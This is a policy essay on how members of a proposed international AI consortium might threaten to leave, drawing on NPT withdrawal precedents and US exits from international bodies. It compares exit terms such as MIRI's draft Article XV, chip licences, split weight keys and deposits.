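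### Iran's threats to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iranian officials have for many years talked of leaving the NPT. In 2012 Joyner quoted a former deputy foreign minister who wrote that Iran would have to reconsider its membership if the West kept denying its right to enrich uranium. Leaving the treaty would remove the main legal argument against Iran's nuclear programme.

Iran's talk of leaving the NPT became more serious after the American and Israeli attacks of 2025 and 2026. On 20 September 2026, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the board that runs parliament's business, Iranian state television reported (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). The bill's sponsor argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Nine days later, a deputy speaker said parliament would consider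 the proposal (Israel National News, *Iranian official*, 2026).

Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, disagreed, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He said that Iran would not leave, on the instructions of higher officials, and should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. He warned that even debating withdrawal could add to the country's burdens.

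In mid-November, Iranian MPs were still debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Two days after that report, a senior MP called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026).

Bakhshayesh Ardestani's argument fits the theory well. A state that announced its exit without having a weapon would invite another attack during what Samore calls the window of vulnerability, so leaving could easily be worse than staying. The threat may still have some value, because other governments want inspectors in Iran and cannot be sure that its leaders will keep seeing exit as the worse option. North Korea obtained talks with the United States in 1993 after giving notice of withdrawal and before suspending it, whereas Iran has mostly talked about giving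 notice.

A consortium member with a half-built AI system might likewise do best to hint at leaving until the system worked.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every international organisation the United States belonged to. *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations*, published by the French policy institute IDDRI, treats that order as the first of four stages. The United States has since left the World Health Organization, and its exit from UNESCO, which it has left and rejoined twice before, takes effect on 31 December 2026. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them in the UN system.

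The withdrawal list was less sweeping than it looked. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that it included only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs, among them a study group on lead and zinc. Some of the UN bodies listed, such as the UN University, do not have states as members. The United States stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes.

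Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas generally see exits as an extreme form of negotiation, and expect that a later US administration may rejoin some of these bodies. That is plausible for UNESCO, but it is hard to see a single announcement covering 66 bodies as a set of separate negotiations. Some of these exits look more like a government leaving bodies it no longer wanted to belong to. The remaining members may also mind less than they would have expected. The researchers suggest that the World Health Organization's members might not have agreed on their pandemic treaty if the United States had still been taking part, though the organisation also lost American money and expertise.

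The United States would have more influence in Forethought's project than in almost any of the bodies it has left, so it would have less reason to leave. But its threats to leave would be easy to believe, because it has left many organisations before and would have half of the project's computing power on its soil.

### Hosts, suppliers and states that only ask questions

Consortium members would start with very different amounts of leverage. In each row of this table, the consortium is again worth 100 with all its members, and the gain is split equally.

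| Member | Its value alone | The others' value without it | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts most of the chips | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| M in the first example | 5 | 70 | 17.5 |
| Only pays dues and asks questions | 5 | 90 | 7.5 |

The host gets the most because it could keep running the machines, lawfully or not, and the others would have to replace them.

A supplier can have leverage without hosting anything. Forethought lists threats that other countries could use to persuade the United States to join an international project. They could threaten to withhold advanced chips or chipmaking machines, supply China instead, or forbid their citizens to work on American AI. Forethought adds that these threats might not need to be very credible, because its proposal would require little of the United States. The Netherlands, where ASML makes its machines, could make the same threats as a member,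 even with no answers in its archive.

Smaller members could also threaten to leave together. Under Forethought's plan, the remaining founders could not unlock the stored weights if four left. If three had already decided to leave, an undecided fourth might be able to ask for large concessions in return for staying.

### Leverage as answers accumulate

The value M could get on its own would tend to rise as it collected answers, hired engineers and learned to use the advice. But the others would probably also need M less over time, because its money matters most while the consortium is building data centres, and its researchers matter most before the others have learned their methods. If the value M could get on its own rises from 5 to 15 while the value the others could get without it rises from 70 to 80, M's share is (100 + 15 − 80) / 2 = 17.5, the same as before.

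For a state that contributes little, a large archive may be more a reason to leave than a source of leverage. If the member in the table that only pays dues had an archive that let it get 15 alone, it and the others would have 15 + 90 = 105 apart, more than the 100 they have together. Giving it 15 to stay would leave the others with 85, less than the 90 they would have if it left.

The archive also loses value as it goes out of date, so a member's leverage could peak and then fall. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are more likely to withdraw when their power is declining, because they expect to bargain from a weaker position later. A member might therefore make its demands soon after receiving an unusually valuable set of answers.

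### Why the others might withhold answers early

The other members could anticipate this. Suppose that M asks for help with chip design, and the answers would add 2 to the consortium's total value and 6 to what M could get on its own. If the gain is split equally, M's share rises from 17.5 to (102 + 11 − 70) / 2 = 21.5, and the others' share falls from 82.5 to 80.5. The others would then have a reason to refuse, even though the answers would increase the total value.

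If the outside option is only a minimum, the other members have no such reason to ration answers. M's value alone is now 11, still well below its share, so its threat to leave is empty. The members split the extra 2 equally, and the others get 83.5. The disagreement between the two theories therefore matters in practice. Governments that expected any dispute to end in a sudden break would ration answers from the start, while governments that trusted each other to keep talking could share them more freely.

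Rationing has its own drawbacks. M would get less from its membership and would hurry to ask its most useful questions before the rules became stricter. The other members would also have to judge each question by what the answer might let M do alone, which is much harder than it looks in the example.

### The threat to expel

The other members can also threaten to expel M. Under the original terms they would lose by doing so, since they get 82.5 with M and 70 without it. The threat becomes credible only if M demands more than 30, which would leave them with less than 70. In this example, the threat of expulsion therefore caps M's share at 30 but does not push it down to 5.

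If expelled, M might also build a rival system, since it would probably no longer accept the training ban. If that risk lowered the value the others could get without M from 70 to 60, M could demand up to 40 before they preferred to expel it. The others would be in the strongest position early on, when M had few answers and had not trained any engineers on those answers.

About a fifth of the exits in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data are suspensions that other members imposed. Some suspended members have later left entirely. West African organisations suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups, and the three then left the regional bloc, ECOWAS, and formed their own alliance.

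### Asking the advisor whether to leave

A government thinking of leaving would want to ask the advisor what would happen if it did. A good answer could include estimates of how long the state would need to build its own system, what it would lose in the meantime and how much the other members would offer to keep it. Those members could ask the same questions about that state.

If everyone received the same accurate answers, bluffing would be difficult. A member that would get 15 on its own could not persuade the others that it would get 25. Muthoo explains that strikes and other costly delays often happen because one side knows something the other does not, and holding out is the only convincing way to show it. Shared estimates could remove some of these delays. They would also help a member whose threat was real, because it would not have to give notice of withdrawal to prove the threat.

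If only M received the answer, the result might be worse than if nobody had asked. M would know exactly how strong its position was, but the others would have to guess and might dismiss a real threat to leave as a bluff.

M would have reasons not to ask the advisor. The consortium could record the question, and the other members would learn that M was considering leaving. M might also distrust the answer, because the members who control the advisor would benefit if it advised M to stay, and M could not easily check whether they had interfered with it. M might therefore ask an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

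The founders could forbid such questions, but they would have trouble defining which ones to ban. A finance ministry that asked what a national data centre would cost might be planning an exit or an ordinary cloud service. Even perfect advice would not guarantee a settlement, because two governments that had each promised their voters not to give in could read the same forecast and still be unable to compromise.

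## Terms that limit what a departing member can take

A member's threat to leave is stronger if the member can take chips, answers and trained staff with it. The founders could weaken that threat by writing exit terms into the treaty. Governments have argued about such terms since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, and researchers have recently drafted some for AI.

### Reforms proposed after North Korea's withdrawal

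Several proposals would have given the UN Security Council a regular role in withdrawals from the NPT. Bunn and Rhinelander report that Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wanted any notice of withdrawal to trigger an automatic review by the Council. A panel of former ministers and presidents wanted inspectors to check immediately whether the departing state had complied with the treaty. Germany proposed barring states in breach of the treaty from withdrawing.

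A review takes little effort, but the departing state loses nothing unless the Council then acts, and one permanent member can prevent that. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Goldschmidt (2018), who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, proposed a way to make a veto less likely. The Council would declare in advance that any notice of withdrawal is a threat to international peace, and the five permanent members would add that they did not intend to veto sanctions if they were alone in opposing them. This statement would not bind them, and it might have changed little in 2003, because China and Russia both opposed the Council's involvement then.

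France and Japan wanted a departing state to stay liable for breaches it had committed as a member. This is already the general rule of treaty law, so governments would have given up almost nothing by agreeing to it.

Safeguards that outlast membership would have made more difference. When a state leaves the NPT, its ordinary safeguards agreement lapses, and the state can then make weapons in the plants that inspectors had been watching. Bunn and Timerbaev describe a European Union proposal from 2005 that would have required everything a member had developed for peaceful purposes to stay in peaceful use, under inspection, after the member left. A similar German proposal from 2004 included know-how and came closest to a rule on retained knowledge, but inspectors can check what a plant produces much more easily than what its engineers do with their training.

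An older type of safeguards agreement covers a particular plant or shipment and stays in force if the state leaves the treaty. Goldschmidt wants exporters to require one before they deliver sensitive technology, because a state that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to sign one.

A right of return lets a supplier take back material or equipment if the recipient leaves or breaks an agreement. Goldschmidt (2006) notes in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the IAEA's statute already gives the agency this right over what it has supplied itself, if a state breaks the rules and does not correct the breach. France and the European Union wanted a similar right for equipment that states had supplied. Goldschmidt considers it unrealistic to expect a state that has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to send equipment back.

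### Which reforms governments adopted

The NPT's members adopted none of these proposals at their 2005 conference, which ended without agreed conclusions. In September 2009, the Security Council included weaker versions of several in Resolution 1887, which it passed unanimously. According to the text in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009), the Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing. It urged exporters to require lasting safeguards on whatever they supplied, but only encouraged them to require a right to demand its return.

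Goldschmidt points out that the resolution is not legally binding, and that its clause on lasting safeguards does not cover facilities a state has built for itself. The clause would therefore not have covered the reactor that made North Korea's plutonium. If Iran carried out its threat to leave, its withdrawal would be the first test of the Council's promise to act without delay.

The NPT's members have still not filled these gaps. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that their May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The next is due in 2031. *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (Goldschmidt, 2020) argues that since nobody can deny states the right to leave, governments should agree on ways to discourage withdrawal before the next case arises.

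An AI consortium could apply Goldschmidt's advice about timing to chips by leasing them to members instead of selling them, under a contract that allows inspections from the first day and continues after withdrawal. A departing member might still refuse to return the chips, but the other members would have a clear legal claim and a recent record of where the chips were.

### Article XV of MIRI's draft agreement

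The most detailed exit terms for AI are probably those in the draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely be catastrophic. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* puts the price of such a cluster at roughly $500,000 in 2025 and compares it to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

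Under Article XV, a withdrawal would go as follows:

1. The state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and gives twelve months' notice.
2. During those months it helps the other parties certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves.
3. It hands its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment over to approved control outside its territory, or disables them permanently.
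4. After leaving, it remains exposed to what the draft calls protective actions if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Sanctions would normally come first.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties in the second and third steps go beyond those they could readily find in past withdrawal clauses. They support these duties because other states might follow if one left to race towards superintelligence, and because a state that had verifiably given up its chips would be less likely to be attacked.

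Critics say these terms are underdeveloped given their importance, and they doubt that a superpower would sign a treaty that could require it to surrender its own computing power. A member of the MIRI team has conceded having little confidence in the particular terms and expects governments to negotiate them at length. The treaty's governing council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so it is hard to see how the council could supervise the departure of either.

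### What a consortium could use from Article XV

MIRI's treaty would halt development of more powerful AI, whereas a consortium would build and use a powerful system. This difference affects what a departing state would have and what terms it might accept.

The duties in Article XV concern hardware, so a state could comply fully and still keep its files and engineers. Under a halt this may be tolerable, since nobody would have had a superhuman advisor to learn from. But a departing consortium member might have millions of the advisor's answers, and inspectors could not certify that it was unable to use them.

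It would also be harder to persuade a departing state to give up its chips than under MIRI's treaty, where the remaining parties would have renounced superintelligence themselves. The remaining consortium members would keep the advisor while making this demand, and a government that distrusted them would probably see it as a threat. If the demand covered every cluster above 16 H100s, the state would also lose most of its means of running ordinary AI services.

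A consortium could still use a milder version. It could make inspections mandatory during the notice period, require the removal of only those clusters large enough to train a rival to the advisor, and agree in advance on sanctions against a former member that started such a training run. These terms would lengthen the hardware part of the breakout time, which retained knowledge does little to shorten.

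### Splitting control of the weights

Under Forethought's plan, a founder that left alone could not unlock the stored weights, but its fragment of the key would still count towards the six needed.

If one founder left, the remaining eight could make the departed founder's fragment useless by creating a new set of fragments and destroying their old ones. They would have to destroy the old fragments carefully, because five of them plus the departed founder's could unlock any copy of the weights encrypted with the old key.

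Splitting the key costs little, but it does not affect answers or staff.

### Kill switches and chip licences

Scher and colleagues list three stronger options that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install mutual kill switches that would let either one permanently shut down the other's chips. All new AI chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working. Or the members could put important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left.

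According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip licence would be a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computing. When the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new key. If several founders had to approve each key, a departing member's chips would stop working soon after the others refused.

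How soon depends on the size of the licence. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. If a state had 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed, it could do this many operations in 30 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶

That is a tenth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, so a state that left just after receiving a 30-day licence could not finish a training run at the limit. A state with a million chips could finish one, so licences would have to be shorter.

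Licences could also leave a former member with some use of its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would be useful for running models but not for training them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting the speed of the connections between chips, so that nobody could join them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. A hospital could keep using its AI system under either arrangement, which might make the exit terms easier to accept.

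These locks may not hold against a government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes adding licensing to existing chips by updating their built-in software, but concedes that this would not be perfectly secure. A departing member would have the chips in its own buildings and could assign its best engineers to breaking the locks. Stronger locks would have to be part of the hardware, and engineers still have to develop these without making the chips much slower or more expensive. Hardware locks also would not restrict chips that members already owned.

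Shared switches also create risks for the members that stay. Under Forethought's plan, a founder leaving on bad terms could use them to shut down the advisor before it left. The others would need to cancel its access on the day it gave notice, or sooner. Even a loyal member could threaten to use its switch in a dispute over money. Requiring six of nine founders to agree to a shutdown would prevent this, but it would also slow a shutdown in an emergency.

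Putting the chips in a third country avoids the need for locks, but the host gains the leverage that the departing member loses and could seize the machines.

### Limiting answers

Rationing, dating and reading rooms would all reduce the archive a member could build up. The consortium could also release a long answer in stages, sending each part only after the member had reported on the previous one.

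Suppose the advisor has designed a twelve-step process for making a new kind of battery, and members receive it in stages. A member that left after receiving the seventh step would not have the last five. It might work some of them out, but it would no longer have the advisor to correct its mistakes. Staging would not work for a proof or a short piece of code, which is of little use until it is complete.

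Staging also trains the member's engineers, which its designers might not want. To report on each step, the engineers would have to carry it out, and they would acquire tacit knowledge that officials who merely filed the answer away would lack. That knowledge would leave them best able to manage without the text the consortium was holding back.

### Mixed teams and offers to staff

Teams of mixed nationality can make it harder to work in secret. Urenco's enrichment plant in the Netherlands employs British, Dutch and German staff, and Bunn and Timerbaev think the Dutch employees would probably notice if their German colleagues began to make material for bombs. In a consortium's laboratory, mixed teams could notice if one government's staff were copying methods or running unauthorised experiments. This would help only if they reported it to someone who acted on it, which did not happen when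 Frits Veerman reported Khan.

Mixed teams do less to limit what people learn, because if every team includes someone from every member, each government will eventually have staff who know each part of the work. The laboratory could instead assign each nationality to only one part, but the history of biological weapons programmes suggests that specialists who cannot talk to each other tend to work badly.

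A consortium could keep departing members from taking the technology by giving members only the product. Iran was one of the original partners in Eurodif, a multinational company whose enrichment plant was in France. It dropped out because it could not absorb its share of the costs, according to Bunn and Timerbaev. Iran's first enrichment machines derived from the Urenco designs that Khan had taken, not from the process used at the Eurodif plant. But members shut out of the laboratory could not check whether anyone had tampered with the AI advisor, and they would have fewer skilled people to oversee it.

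The remaining members could also try to keep the departing member's researchers. Scher and colleagues point to a centre set up in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, and to a 1992 American law that offered visas to up to 750 Soviet scientists. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A consortium could afford to offer a well-paid post to every critical researcher from the departing member. Some would still want to go home, and a government that wanted them back could put pressure on their families.

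### Deposits

Each member could pay a deposit when it joined and lose it if it left. ITER achieves a similar effect by requiring a departing member to still pay its full share of the construction costs.

In the bargaining example, member M could get 15 alone after collecting several years of answers, the others could get 70 without it, and M's share was 22.5 if they split the gain equally. If M would also lose a deposit of 10 by leaving, then leaving is worth only 5 to M. Its share falls to (100 + 5 − 70) / 2 = 17.5, the same as before it had collected the answers.

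If the others keep the forfeited deposit, they have 80 without M, and M's share falls to 12.5. They would also have less reason to treat M well, because they would lose less if it left. The founders could avoid this by sending forfeited deposits to a cause that benefits none of them. If M's outside option only sets a minimum on its share, M gets 17.5 with or without the deposit.

A deposit would not take chips or answers away from a departing member. It would have to be very large to stop a government from leaving if that government was ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on its own AI system, and poorer states might be unable to pay that much. Some governments also accept enormous losses for aims they consider vital. Russia continued its war in Ukraine after Western countries froze roughly $300 billion of its reserves in 2022.

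### Continued access in return for inspection

The other members could reward a state for leaving peacefully. Forethought's project would sell a former member in good standing access to some models and promise not to use AI to violate that state's sovereignty.

Chips might help show that a former member was keeping to the training limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that could verify whether chips outside the member states were complying with an agreement. Many chip owners might welcome this because it would let them show that they had met the conditions of an export licence.

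A former member with continued access would still have the archive and the staff, but it would have less reason to use them to build a rival. However, other members might also leave if they could get most of the benefits without paying dues. The service would therefore have to be clearly worse than membership, but good enough that a former member would accept inspection in exchange for it.

### How harsh terms can backfire

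States may refuse to join a consortium that is painful to leave. U.S. negotiators of the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground wanted a right to withdraw, partly because the Senate might not have consented without one, according to Bunn and Timerbaev. Some senators might have insisted on the freedom to resume testing if China began. China tested a bomb in 1964, but the United States never withdrew.

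Harsh terms would particularly deter states that were unsure about the consortium from joining. Suppose that a state would lose 50 units by leaving. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will want to leave, its expected loss is 5 units, but at 40% the expected loss is 20. States that doubted the project would therefore tend to stay outside, where no training ban would bind them.

A member that wants to go its own way might also cheat in secret to avoid the cost of leaving. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty, especially if the other parties have no technical means of stopping its AI development. A simple comparison shows when a state would prefer an open exit:

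cost of leaving < chance of detection × penalty for cheating

Suppose a state would lose 50 by leaving, while cheating carries a 30% chance of detection and a penalty of 100. Its expected loss from cheating is only 30, so it has reason to cheat rather than leave. The founders could remove that reason by reducing the loss from leaving to below 30 or raising the chance of detection above 50%. In practice they would need a wider margin, because a member that cheated would continue to receive answers.

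Supporters of strict terms reply that staying outside need not be attractive. MIRI argues that a coalition could deter other states from developing superintelligence if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. States would then have to choose between joining and having few chips. This could work for a coalition that included nearly all the suppliers, but the founding members Forethought proposes include the Netherlands and not Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, because leaving Taiwan out might make it easier for China to join. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that shared export controls are hard to protect against a country that later decides to break them.

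The founders could also reserve the harshest terms for states that cheat. Goldschmidt's 2006 plan did this for nuclear technology. Inspectors would get wider powers only if the IAEA found a state in breach, and the state would then have to accept safeguards that survived withdrawal and suspend its most sensitive nuclear work for ten years. A consortium could let a compliant member leave on mild terms, with continued access, but take back the leased chips of one that had secretly trained a rival system. This keeps leaving easy and the penalty for cheating high, as the comparison requires. However, it depends on detecting the cheating, and a large data centre is much easier to detect than a government quietly training a small model on its archive.

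### The remedies compared

The table shows how far each remedy would reach if it worked as intended.

| Remedy | Hardware and weights | Answers | Staff | Bargaining power | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every withdrawal | No | No | No | Slightly reduced | An ally can block action |
| Liability for earlier breaches | No | No | No | Slightly reduced | Very little |
| Inspections that outlast membership | Limits their use | No | No | Reduced | Intrusion after exit |
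| Right of return | Only what others supplied | No | No | Reduced | Hard to enforce |
| Removal or disabling of chips | Yes | No | No | Greatly reduced | States may refuse to join |
| Split key to the weights | Stored weights only | No | No | Reduced, unless several leave together | Slower decisions |
| Kill switches and chip licences | Yes, until someone breaks the locks | No | No | Reduced, but other members gain a threat | Risk of sabotage |
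| Chips in third countries | Yes | No | No | Passes to the host | Dependence on the host |
| Rationed or staged answers | No | Partly | Staging may train them | Reduced | A less useful advisor |
| Mixed national teams | Helps to detect copying | Helps to detect copying | Spreads skills more widely | Little effect | Harder to keep secrets |
| Posts and visas for researchers | No | No | Partly | Slightly reduced | Risk of spying |
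| Forfeited deposits | No | No | No | Reduced | Poorer states may be unable to join |
| Continued access under inspection | Limits their use | Less reason to misuse them | Less reason to misuse their skills | May increase, since leaving costs less | Others may leave too |
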